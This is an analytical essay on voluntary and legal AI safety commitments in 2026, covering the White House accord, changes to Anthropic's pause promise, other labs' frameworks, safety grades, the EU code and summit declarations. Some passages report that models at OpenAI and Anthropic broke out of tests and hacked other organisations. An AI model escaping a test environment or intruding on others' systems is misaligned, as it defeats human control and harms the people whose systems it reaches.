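The White House accord of 29 September 2026 also goes by the name "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

1. Internal controls, with which the company monitors a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should ensure that models don't break into other systems.
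2. An internal team that checks whether these controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

The first layer adds little on dangerous capabilities, because all six companies had published safety frameworks under the Seoul commitments. The part about breaking into other systems responds to the incidents that summer at Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. The outside auditor is the most important addition, especially since few companies had published evidence of sharing information with the government in 2024. But none of the four layers sets a limit on acceptable risk or requires a company to hold back a model while it fixes a problem.

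The accord left room to tighten these terms. Its signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and the accord mentions that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", whereas Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as a finished achievement. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomed it as a path towards self-regulation but thought it left other questions unanswered.

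The accord became somewhat stricter in December, when the companies agreed to deadlines. This modestly supports Wildeford's approach, but the deadlines cover setting up the system, not what it has to achieve.

#### Why so few members did not make it strict

The accord has six signatories, less than a third as many as the Seoul group, but its terms are no stricter. In the treaty models, a coalition stays small because strict terms deter other parties from joining. Asking fewer companies to sign doesn't by itself make the terms strict, so a pledge can have both few signatories and light terms.

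In Seoul, all six companies and 14 other organisations promised to stop work on a model whose risks they couldn't control. The accord has more specific terms on auditing but no equivalent promise.

The organiser probably explains part of this. Trump opposed new AI safety rules and told reporters that companies should police themselves, and Basu describes the accord as deliberately light-touch. The six companies may also have found it hard to agree on more. They ranged from Anthropic, whose chief executive wanted to slow frontier development, to Nvidia, which sells chips to the whole industry. When everyone has to accept the same text, one reluctant company can keep the standard low as easily in a group of six as in a group of 20. The accord also has no single number to serve as a common minimum, like the one that worked in Schmidt and Ockenfels' experiment.

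Amazon and Microsoft didn't sign the accord, although they made both earlier pledges and scored 67% and 73% on the White House commitments. No Chinese developer signed it either.

The accord's small membership could still help with compliance. Six companies are easy to follow, and a missing auditor would be obvious if the companies disclose whom they hire. The government can also put pressure on companies. In June it used its export powers to restrict Anthropic's models, although Anthropic had not broken a pledge. Officials might threaten something similar if a company still has no auditor in January, but the accord does not link a missed deadline to such a step. Taking a model off the market would also be a very severe response to a late appointment, and the other five companies might not believe the government would do it.

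## Company safety policies that depend on what rivals do

Companies also make safety promises in their own policies, where no organiser has to keep a reluctant member from leaving. Twelve companies had such a policy by early 2026, according to GovAI, and Anthropic's was the first. For more than two years, it implied that the company would stop developing a model it couldn't make safe enough. Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or abandoned theirs.

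### From pausing alone to matching rivals

Anthropic's 2023 policy set out "AI Safety Levels", packages of safeguards against misuse and theft that became stricter as models became more capable. Anthropic would pause if a model was about to cross a capability threshold before the matching safeguards were ready.

A footnote made an exception to Anthropic's promise to pause, and GovAI traces how it changed in later versions. In 2023 it applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent. The second version, in October 2024, extended it to any developer that had passed or was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic might then lower its own safeguards, while pressing the US government to regulate. Competitors with weaker safeguards are more common than developers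 about to cause a global catastrophe, so from 2024 the promise depended heavily on what rivals did. Many people still thought the promise was binding, and GovAI criticises Anthropic for not correcting them.

| Version | If safeguards aren't ready | What changes this |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Pause | An extreme emergency caused by a reckless developer |
| October 2024 | Pause | A rival at or near the same threshold without equivalent safeguards |
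| February 2026 | No promise to pause | A clear lead, or proof that all relevant rivals are safe |

The last two versions of Anthropic's policy differ most when Anthropic doesn't know what its rivals are doing. If it knew exactly, they would often lead to the same decision. Under the 2024 version, Anthropic had to conclude that a rival's safeguards were inadequate before it could relax its own. Now rivals' conduct obliges it to delay only if it has strong evidence that all relevant rivals' safeguards are adequate. Anthropic expects to be in doubt often, and in those cases the new policy drops the old one's requirement to pause.

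The old promise did affect what the company built. To reach the third safety level, Anthropic developed classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and a model's answers for help with chemical and biological weapons. It activated that level's safeguards in May 2025, considered the burden reasonable, and has kept them under the new policy. The fourth and fifth levels, which might have required a long pause, were still largely undefined when Anthropic replaced the system.

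### What Anthropic still promises to do alone

In the current version of the policy, 3.4 of July 2026, the main differences between Anthropic's own plans and its recommendations for the industry are:

| Danger | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| A model helps people with basic training to make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep the present safeguards or better ones | Make a strong case that individuals and small teams won't become much more dangerous |
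| A model helps a well-funded team to design new weapons of this kind | Apply those safeguards to more uses and advise governments on the threats | Make the same case for well-funded attackers, probably with much better security |
| A model with access to sensitive systems sabotages them | Publish its assessment of the risk and how it monitors the model | Make a strong case that models won't carry out catastrophic sabotage |
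| Models automate AI research | Pursue ambitious security research, log all critical development work and test models' alignment | Make a strong case that neither hostile states nor the developer's own chief executive could use the models to cause a catastrophe |

Anthropic expects to meet the industry standard for the first and third dangers but doesn't guarantee it. The gap between the recommendations and Anthropic's own promises is widest in the last row, on the security of model weights. RAND, a research organisation, grades this security on a scale up to SL5. The recommendations call for roughly SL4, which according to GovAI would protect against theft by state-level attackers, while Anthropic itself promises to do research on better security.

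Anthropic's recommendations give companies a reason to want wide participation, because they would set the security standard by the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible safety regime. Developers inside the regime would not have to treat one another as potential thieves. If a country with skilled hackers joined and kept to the rules, the other members could meet the standard with less effort. More members would thus make a high standard easier to meet, whereas in the treaty models higher standards tended to drive members away.

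Anthropic also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as public targets rather than hard commitments. It says it will try not to lower them simply because it can't achieve them. By April 2026, Anthropic had launched the security research projects it promised in February and replaced that goal with more detailed ones for the projects. This is a small example of a ratchet, although launching a project is much easier than finishing it.

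Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months. The report also covers unreleased models if they pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports. If Anthropic believes the whole industry is imposing a high risk but goes ahead partly because its own contribution is small, it must explain how its safeguards compare with competitors' and what it has done to encourage regulation. When that argument plays a major role, the report must be approved by both Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company.

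### When rivals' behaviour binds Anthropic

The appendix on competitors contains three promises. The first two apply only to "highly capable" models.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | Delay until it can make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
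| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that case | Delay until its safeguards are at least as good as theirs |
| Strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

None of these covers a close competitor with weak or unknown safeguards, the situation that led Anthropic to rewrite its policy. Anthropic could still pause in that case, but any company is free to do that without a policy. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this is appropriate, and the current version of the policy adds that it would "strongly consider" doing so.

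The second promise is harder to trigger when there are more frontier developers. Suppose, for illustration, that each competitor independently has an 80% chance of being able to prove its models safe. The chance that all of them can is 64% with two competitors and 41% with four. A single careless company can keep the promise from taking effect, even if it accounts for a small part of the risk. Anthropic could have required proof from most competitors instead, much as some treaties come into force once ratifications reach a set threshold.

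The second promise also depends on other developers acting first. If every developer adopted it and none had yet made a strong case for safety, none would have to delay. The promise therefore wouldn't start a joint pause, though it could spread good safeguards once the other companies had them. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, sees these terms as a signal of Anthropic's intentions and thinks that solving the coordination problem would need a different mechanism. He didn't want to promise a pause whenever evidence about rivals was missing, because that could force the company into a costly step that nobody thought was useful.

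#### Which models count

Under the February version, a model was highly capable if Anthropic judged that it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. The current version has two alternative tests. The first is met if models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of the human cost. The second is met if AI progress has doubled in speed and automation of research is a plausible reason. The speed must be double both what Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest sustained progress it has seen without much help from AI.

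In July, Anthropic added that steady progress wouldn't meet the second test even if it would have been dramatically slower without AI tools. If AI doubled the speed of research while a shortage of chips halved it, for example, the threshold would not apply unless the models could also replace the research staff. Anthropic wants the threshold to mark the beginning of rapid self-improvement and admits this is hard to define. This exclusion makes sense for that purpose, but it means models could do a lot of AI research before either promise to delay takes effect.

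### Should Anthropic have kept the promise to pause?

According to Futurism, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, defended the change by telling TIME that the company felt stopping model training "wouldn't actually help anyone", and that unilateral commitments made little sense when "competitors are blazing ahead".

The case for making a company's safety policy depend on what rivals do assumes that rivals would not slow down if the company did. In the race model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a credible commitment slows down rivals that race only under pressure. Karnofsky doubts that this describes the industry. He thinks that some companies close behind the leaders would see a pause as an opportunity, and that a company is more persuasive in calling for a joint slowdown while it is in the lead.

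A pause could still be useful if it convinced governments that the danger was real. But Anthropic found its thresholds much less clear than it had hoped. Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer make a strong case that the risk is low, but passing those tests isn't good evidence that the risk is high. The company supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models came out before such studies finished. Karnofsky expects a pause on evidence like this would look alarmist and help competitors raise money and recruit staff.

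Karnofsky also argues that the old policy distorted Anthropic's judgement. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced the company to stop, which put pressure on staff to conclude that it hadn't. He felt this pressure himself, though he doesn't think it led staff to make any unreasonable decisions. Strict promises have this weakness when the company that made them also decides whether they apply. An outside body could decide instead, but it would need access to very sensitive information.

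#### GovAI's objections

GovAI's Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund disliked the change at first and became more positive after studying it. They still think it makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking a promise to pause would have drawn public criticism and perhaps a government response, but admitting to a high risk in a report and defending the decision to go ahead probably won't. Williams and Freund hope other companies will adopt risk reports too, but they worry that some will use the change as an excuse to weaken their policies without becoming more transparent.

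They argue that Anthropic could make more promises that don't depend on what rivals do. It could commit to a minimum staff or budget for its safety goals, or require the board to approve every model above a certain capability. Neither would force it to fall far behind its rivals. They also argue that if the problem is one of collective action, the company should campaign harder for regulation than it has.

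Their other main criticism is that Anthropic largely grades itself. A full outside review of a risk report is required only if the report covers a highly capable model and leaves out information that readers need to judge the risk. Anthropic partly addressed this in April by giving the trust the power to request a review and approve the reviewers. Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* reports that Chris Painter of METR also welcomed the public reports but warned of a "frog-boiling" effect, in which a series of small compromises might each seem reasonable but together lead to serious danger.

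On balance, GovAI's researchers think openly dropping the promise was better than keeping it and then using the exception, because the exception would have encouraged Anthropic to understate the risk it was adding. They had doubted that the company would ever pause. If they were right, the old promise was less stringent than its wording, and dropping it reduced safety less than it seems.

However, a promise can be useful even if the company would break it in the most extreme case. Anthropic's promise led it to build the classifiers, because missing a public target would have been embarrassing and meeting it was manageable. In the treaty model with fixed obligations, the penalty needed to keep a member in grows with the square of the extra effort. Embarrassment may therefore have been enough to enforce the third safety level but not a pause that could last for years. This supports keeping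 strict promises where one company can manage them, as Anthropic has done with its present safeguards, and it supports GovAI's suggestion of more such promises.

### What the other leading developers changed

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers describe in their written comments how OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta changed their promises to pause. They also describe who can let a model go ahead, which matters because someone must decide whether a rival's behaviour justifies lower standards. The entries for Anthropic come from its policy.

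| Company | What happened to the promise to pause | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Dropped, with some promises to delay that depend on rivals | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, plus the board and trust if the case relies heavily on rivals' risks |
| OpenAI | Weakened, with room to adjust requirements in response to competitors | Leadership, which can override the Safety Advisory Group |
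| Google DeepMind | In effect void | Unclear |
| Meta | Weakened | Unclear, but the framework gives the board no power over releases |

OpenAI starts with a set of requirements that its clause lets it adjust in response to competitors, much like Anthropic's 2024 exception, whereas Anthropic now starts with modest promises and adds to them when competitors are safe. OpenAI's starting point is stricter, but its leadership can overrule the company's safety advisers and may find it easy to depart from those requirements. Anthropic requires two further approvals, which makes it harder to excuse a risky release by pointing to rivals, though both approving bodies are part of the company's own governance.

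One reviewer thought all the developers now shared a rule that "strict application is not required when competitors do not apply similar practices". This could lower standards everywhere, because each company could cite the others' weak safeguards and relax its own without breaking its policy. Contributions in the public goods experiments fell in a similar way, because players gave slightly less than they expected others to give. A clause that lets a company relax its safeguards needs at least a fixed minimum, such as Anthropic's promise to keep its present safeguards.

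Another reviewer blamed Anthropic's retreat for weakening frameworks throughout the industry. GovAI had warned that this could happen, and many companies did model their frameworks on Anthropic's. But the four companies that weakened their promises faced the same competition and might have done so independently, so their similar changes don't show how much they influenced one another.

### What expert grades can establish

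The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index assesses nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, from risk assessment to information sharing. The institute collected evidence up to 3 June, including survey answers from five of the companies. Seven reviewers each graded the areas they knew about, and a company's overall score is the average of its six area scores.

| Company | Score (maximum 4.3) | Grade |
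|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F |

Anthropic's overall grade was also C+ in the previous edition, before it dropped the promise to pause. It got the best grade for safety frameworks, a B-, in the edition in which reviewers criticised its retreat. These judgements may be consistent, since its policy is more detailed than its competitors' and the risk reports are new. But the overall grade can hide the loss of one important promise, because it also covers matters such as watermarks and user privacy.

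The finding on withdrawn promises is more useful than the grades because anyone can check it by comparing two versions of a published policy. The grades depend much more on judgement. Reviewers chose their own weights for the indicators within each area, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how far they disagreed. The gap between Anthropic and Mistral is too large for the choice of weights to explain, but the 0.01 gap between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud is meaningless.

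Grades also can't show how a company will act under pressure. The institute has to assume that companies' official reports are true, and it acknowledges that when little public information is available, it often can't tell whether a company has poor safety practices or is just secretive. Four companies with no safety framework got slightly better marks in that area, mainly because they had signed outside commitments. One reviewer considered those signatures generic. Signing a pledge can therefore improve a company's reputation a little even if the company has done nothing else.

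The institute wants to reduce large-scale risks from AI, and some indicators reflect its own views and activities, such as whether a company answered the institute's survey or endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence. A company could reasonably refuse to endorse that statement and still test its models carefully.

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and one of the reviewers, goes further than the published finding: according to the Future of Life Institute, he believes companies now plan to release new systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". Anthropic's policy permits a release in that situation but doesn't commit the company to one. The reviewers want companies to treat the promise to pause as binding whatever competitors do, but they don't explain what a company should do if pausing would merely let a careless rival take the lead.

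### Proposals for joint restraint in 2026

Several of the companies that dropped unilateral promises have since called for everyone to slow down together. In June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said within days of each other that they supported having the option to slow or pause frontier development. Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, also said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute points out that these statements didn't commit any company to go first. A pause would need several well-funded companies, in countries including the US and China, to stop at the same time on identical terms that outsiders could verify. The companies didn't say what would start or end a pause, or who would decide.

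By autumn the proposals had become more specific.

| Proposal | What companies would do | Whose agreement it needs |
|---|---|---|
| June statements | Slow or pause frontier development | Leading companies in several countries, including China |
| Amodei, November | Accept outside tests, government power to block risky training, and a waiting period between generations of models | Lawmakers |
| Altman and Brockman, November | Stay below a shared capability limit until they can show adequate safeguards | The other leading developers |

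Elon Musk, Hassabis and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported Amodei's September call for a slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed a law for frontier developers. It would require risk assessments, place evaluators inside companies, and make a developer wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still opposes a general pause.

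A legal waiting period directly addresses the reason Anthropic gave for abandoning its own promise, because if all American developers have to wait, none of them loses its place to another by waiting. It would not stop a developer beyond the reach of US law from catching up, which may be one reason for proposing months rather than years. Trump's adviser David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios (*AI leaders beg*, December 2026), meaning that the leading companies would shape the rules to protect themselves. That risk is real, because large companies can handle inspections more easily than small ones. A law that applied only to the most capable models would reduce it.

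Altman and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman proposed instead that developers agree among themselves on how far AI may exceed human abilities. The limits would rise over time, but a developer could pass each one only after showing that it had adequate safeguards. This resembles the if-then commitments of 2023, except that developers would share thresholds instead of each having their own. The Next Web reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026) that Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. Their plan for shared limits depends on other companies joining, even though that preference sounds unconditional.

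#### Finding a number to agree on

A shared capability limit requires a common measure, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means that, on average, the model is as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so the limit would be a minimum perplexity.

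In experiments by Schmidt and Ockenfels, groups did best when they negotiated one minimum for everyone. Perplexity would give AI companies a number to negotiate over. Unlike a limit on computing power, it would also reflect better algorithms when they improve a model's predictions.

Kaplan replied on 4 December in Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate. He also expects a perplexity limit to push companies towards reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error on tasks. This can make a model much better at writing software without making it any better at predicting ordinary text, so the limit might slow one kind of progress while companies put more money into another.

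These are strong objections to using perplexity alone. A combination of measures would be harder to manipulate but would give companies more to argue about. Kaplan's decision to publish the figures may be more useful than the measure itself, because conditional promises work only if companies know where their rivals stand.

### The antitrust obstacle

US antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors that limit what they offer customers. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business, alleging that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting an AI slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one.

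Even if the lawsuit fails, it may make companies more careful about what they promise one another. The legal risk probably increases with stringency, because a joint promise to hold back better models limits what customers can buy, while a joint promise to hire auditors hardly affects them. The risk may also increase with participation, because customers have fewer alternatives when all the leading developers agree to wait, so the most effective pledges could also be the most exposed to a lawsuit.

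This risk varies among the proposals. Altman and Brockman's plan needs competitors to agree on when they may build better products, which is close to what the subscribers object to. Anthropic's policy is safer because the company decides alone how to respond to what it observes, although a court might disagree if several companies discussed their conditions and then published matching ones. Amodei's legislation would largely avoid the problem because companies can obey a law without agreeing with one another.

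In November, the US Chamber of Commerce published antitrust experts' answers to this question in *AI & Antitrust*. Most of the experts opposed a formal antitrust exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could help companies work out which safety talks the government would tolerate, but it wouldn't by itself prevent customers from suing.

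## Partial signature, legal backing and declarations by states

It is easier to keep companies in a pledge if the law requires much the same of those that refuse to sign. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, for example, explains how companies can meet duties that the EU's AI Act imposes on them whether or not they sign. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is relevant only to developers of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

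### Who signed the EU code

In September 2026, the list of signatories in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* looked like this:

| Position | Companies |
|---|---|
| Signed all three chapters | 21, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI |
| Signed only safety and security | xAI |
| Not on the list | Meta, Nvidia, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Zhipu (Z.ai) and others |

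The number of signatories is a poor measure of how much of the risk the code covers, because most of the 21 are small companies that probably don't build models advanced enough for the safety chapter to apply. Most of the leading American developers signed the code in full, while none of the leading Chinese developers signed any part of it.

Refusing to sign doesn't free a company from any legal duty. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a non-signatory must show by other means that it obeys the Act, such as by comparing its own measures with those in the code. It may also get more requests for information and for access to test its models. Signatories have a simpler way to prove compliance, and Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that they could expect smaller fines.

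That is a modest disadvantage, and Meta accepted it by not signing. The company said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act, although the European Commission insists that the code adds no obligations. Meta has accepted a separate voluntary EU code on labelling AI-made content, De Biase reports in *Anche Meta accetta lo standard europeo per la trasparenza dei contenuti* (2026). That code has more than 180 signatories, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

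The penalty for leaving the EU code can be small because a company gains so little by leaving. Unlike a country that leaves a treaty, a company that leaves the code still has to reduce the same risks, and it loses only the easier paperwork. The law is the main deterrent to free riding, as long as the Commission also enforces it against non-signatories.

### What partial signature achieved

xAI said that it supported AI safety but considered the copyright rules an overreach. If the Commission had accepted only full signatures, xAI might have stayed out altogether, as Meta did. By letting it choose, the Commission kept a frontier developer in the chapter on severe risks and lost its signature only on copyright and transparency. xAI must still show by other means that it meets its legal duties on both.

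The safety chapter is also the most demanding of the three. A signatory must write a safety framework, assess each advanced model for four named dangers (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation), and go ahead with the model only if it judges the risks acceptable. The signatory sets its own criteria for acceptable risk but must explain them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

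Partial signature kept xAI in the right part of the code, but it is less clear that signing changed what the company did. xAI published its final safety framework weeks after it signed the chapter, but it had already promised that framework under the Seoul commitments, and the Future of Life Institute's reviewers still failed the company a year later.

This outcome also depended on which part xAI disliked. Copyright and catastrophic risk have little to do with each other, so dropping one chapter doesn't weaken the other. An organiser would take a much larger risk by letting companies choose among safety duties, for example by accepting a company that commits to testing but not to security against theft. Letting a developer sign the two easier chapters and skip the one on safety would also be much riskier, though the Commission lists no company that has done this.

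### A year of leniency, then enforcement

The Commission also overlooked breaches, but it announced this in advance and set an end date. It said that from August 2025 it would treat signatories that had not yet fulfilled all their commitments as acting in good faith and would not fault them for violating the Act. From 2 August 2026, it would enforce full compliance with fines. Models on the market before August 2025 must comply by August 2027.

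None of the voluntary AI pledges had a grace period with an end date like this one. An end date lets an organiser be lenient to companies that need time without suggesting to the others that deadlines don't matter. However, the EU's offer probably gave companies little reason to sign, because the Commission had no power to fine anyone for these breaches during that first year.

Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, test models, order changes and take a model off the EU market. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models*, puts the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. For a company with €20 billion in yearly sales, 3% would be €600 million. A company can be fined just for refusing to answer a request for information.

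*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained the power to do so. The requests went to developers of general-purpose AI, with extra questions for those whose models pose the most serious risks. The most closely watched cases involve OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had broken out of tests that summer and hacked other organisations. Both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the AI Office judged these insufficient and used its formal powers to ask for more.

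In November the Commission sent the companies further questions, asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had since changed, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Bloomberg reported that by early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which might open that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing their replies, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

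OpenAI and Anthropic had both signed all three chapters, but this did not prevent the incidents or protect the companies from questions about them. Although signatories can withdraw at any time, both were still on the list in September, after the first requests. Withdrawing would have gained them little, because the Commission can investigate under the Act either way.

Enforcement has three weaknesses so far. First, the Act exempts research, and the incidents happened during tests. Officials may argue that the companies failed to assess the risks of their internal work, but legal experts doubt that the Act covers such work. Second, the AI Office depends heavily on what companies declare about themselves, as several civil society groups complained in an open letter in November. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, quotes Brando Benifei, one of the MEPs who led work on the Act, as saying that the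 EU learned of OpenAI's breach from a company blog post. Third, the unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff in July, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

### Did voluntary frameworks harden into law?

Wildeford hopes that voluntary commitments will become law, as they did in aviation, and parts of them have. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. Since January 2026, it has required large developers of the most powerful models to publish a safety framework and follow it. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing on changes that brought it close to California's law. The RAISE Act is due to take effect in January 2027.

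| Element | Seoul commitments | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, as amended) | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Published | Published | Published | Sent to the AI Office, with a public summary only where needed |
| Who sets the risk thresholds | The company | The company | The company | The company, for at least four named dangers |
| No release if risks are too high | Yes | No | No | Yes |
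| Outside evaluation | Where appropriate | Company must say whether and how it uses it | Much as in California | Required, with exceptions |
| Reporting of serious incidents | None | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Within 72 hours | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | None | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of turnover or €15 million, for breaking the Act |

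The documentation commitments carried over into the rules more fully than the promise to hold back a dangerous model. All three sets of rules adopted the written framework and added incident reporting, which the Seoul text didn't mention. In 2024, California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, that would have banned the release of a model with an unreasonable risk of causing critical harm, but Newsom vetoed it. New York's legislature passed a similar ban in June 2025, but the changes agreed with Hochul removed it.

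The ban remains in the EU code and has become more important there since several companies weakened their own policies. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, but as a signatory it has still agreed to go ahead with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. The code replaces only part of what Anthropic's earlier policy promised, because this commitment applies only to models for the EU market and depends heavily on the company's own judgement.

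California's law also does less than it seems to stop companies from weakening their commitments. A company can be fined for breaking its own framework, but it can weaken the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Fines for broken promises may lead companies to promise less. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for the California law in December 2025, which keeps its legal duties apart from the more ambitious goals in its voluntary policy.

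#### Cause or coincidence

Voluntary frameworks came before these laws but did not necessarily cause them. The Council of the EU gave the AI Act its final approval on 21 May 2024, the same day that companies announced the Seoul commitments. The Act and its duties for advanced models would therefore exist without Seoul. In California, SB 1047 was before the legislature by February 2024, three months before the Seoul summit.

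The frameworks probably influenced what the laws require. In SB 53's findings, California's legislators note that major developers have made publishing frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them report consistently or fully enough. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 partly because the bill wrote into law what leading developers already did. A duty that companies have already taken on is easier to make compulsory, much as substitutes for CFCs made it easier to tighten the Montreal Protocol.

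Signing a pledge didn't make companies accept stricter law, though. OpenAI, Google and Meta all signed at Seoul, then opposed SB 1047 a few months later. California then settled for a law that mostly required what those companies had promised, but left out the promise to stop. The voluntary frameworks may therefore have given legislators a starting point while also making it easier for them to go no further. It is hard to tell which effect was larger, because nobody knows what California would have passed if no company had published a framework.

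The US federal government turned a voluntary pledge into a requirement and then dropped the requirement. Three months after the White House commitments of July 2023, President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their test results to the government. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025, and Congress has passed nothing to replace it. An order that one president can cancel doesn't lock in stricter rules. State AI laws may not last either, because in December 2025 Trump told the Justice Department to challenge them in court.

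The record therefore supports a weaker claim than Wildeford's aviation example suggests. Voluntary pledges can give lawmakers tested, affordable requirements, but they don't seem to create the political will to enact them. The most demanding promises are also the most likely to be dropped before they become law.

### Declarations signed by states

Governments have made their own promises at four AI summits. Many more governments signed the later texts, which contained less about severe risks.

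| Summit | Who signed | Wording on safety |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the US, the UK and China | The most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers' statement) | 27 countries and the EU, including the US and the UK but not China | Work towards shared thresholds for severe risks, such as help with biological weapons or evading human oversight |
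| Paris, February 2025 | 58 countries, including China but not the US or the UK | AI should be "safe, secure and trustworthy", among other things |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 88 countries and international organisations, including the US, the UK and China | "Secure, trustworthy and robust" AI, mainly through voluntary measures |

At first sight, these texts show a trade-off between stringency and participation. The most specific text, from Seoul, has the fewest signatories, and one of the vaguest has the most. The Paris Call of November 2026 also fits this pattern, since its promises are fairly specific and only six countries signed it.

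But the Bletchley declaration doesn't fit this pattern, because both the US and China signed it and it contains the strongest warning of the four declarations. The signatories could agree to that warning because it committed them to almost nothing, so countries gave up less between Bletchley and New Delhi than the change in tone suggests.

Politics explains the later declarations' weaker content at least as well as the growing number of signatories does. Each host chose its summit's theme. Britain held a safety summit, France an action summit and India an impact summit, and the later hosts cared more about investment and access to AI. Trump also replaced Biden three weeks before the Paris summit, where his vice-president, JD Vance, told delegates that too much regulation could kill a growing industry.

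The US and the UK, the best-known countries not to sign the Paris statement, also had different reasons. The US was hostile to international regulation, while the British government complained that the statement was unclear about global governance and didn't do enough on national security. If the statement was diluted to attract signatories, it failed to attract two of the most important ones. A weaker text on safety would not have satisfied the UK, although a stronger one would have been even less attractive to the US.

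In New Delhi, the US signed a text that relied on voluntary, industry-led measures, which suited the Trump administration better. This is the best evidence in the series that easier terms brought back a major country, but it is only one case, and the US may also have had diplomatic reasons to support India as host.

Ministers in Seoul wanted proposals for risk thresholds ready for the Paris summit, the only task with anything like a deadline. The Paris statement contained no thresholds. Nobody faced any consequence, as with the companies that never published frameworks, and the US administration that had agreed to the task had left office by then.

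### What the US and China agreed in 2026

An agreement between just the US and China would cover the home countries of almost all frontier developers. In 2026, the two governments agreed on more about AI than in previous years, but mostly to hold talks.

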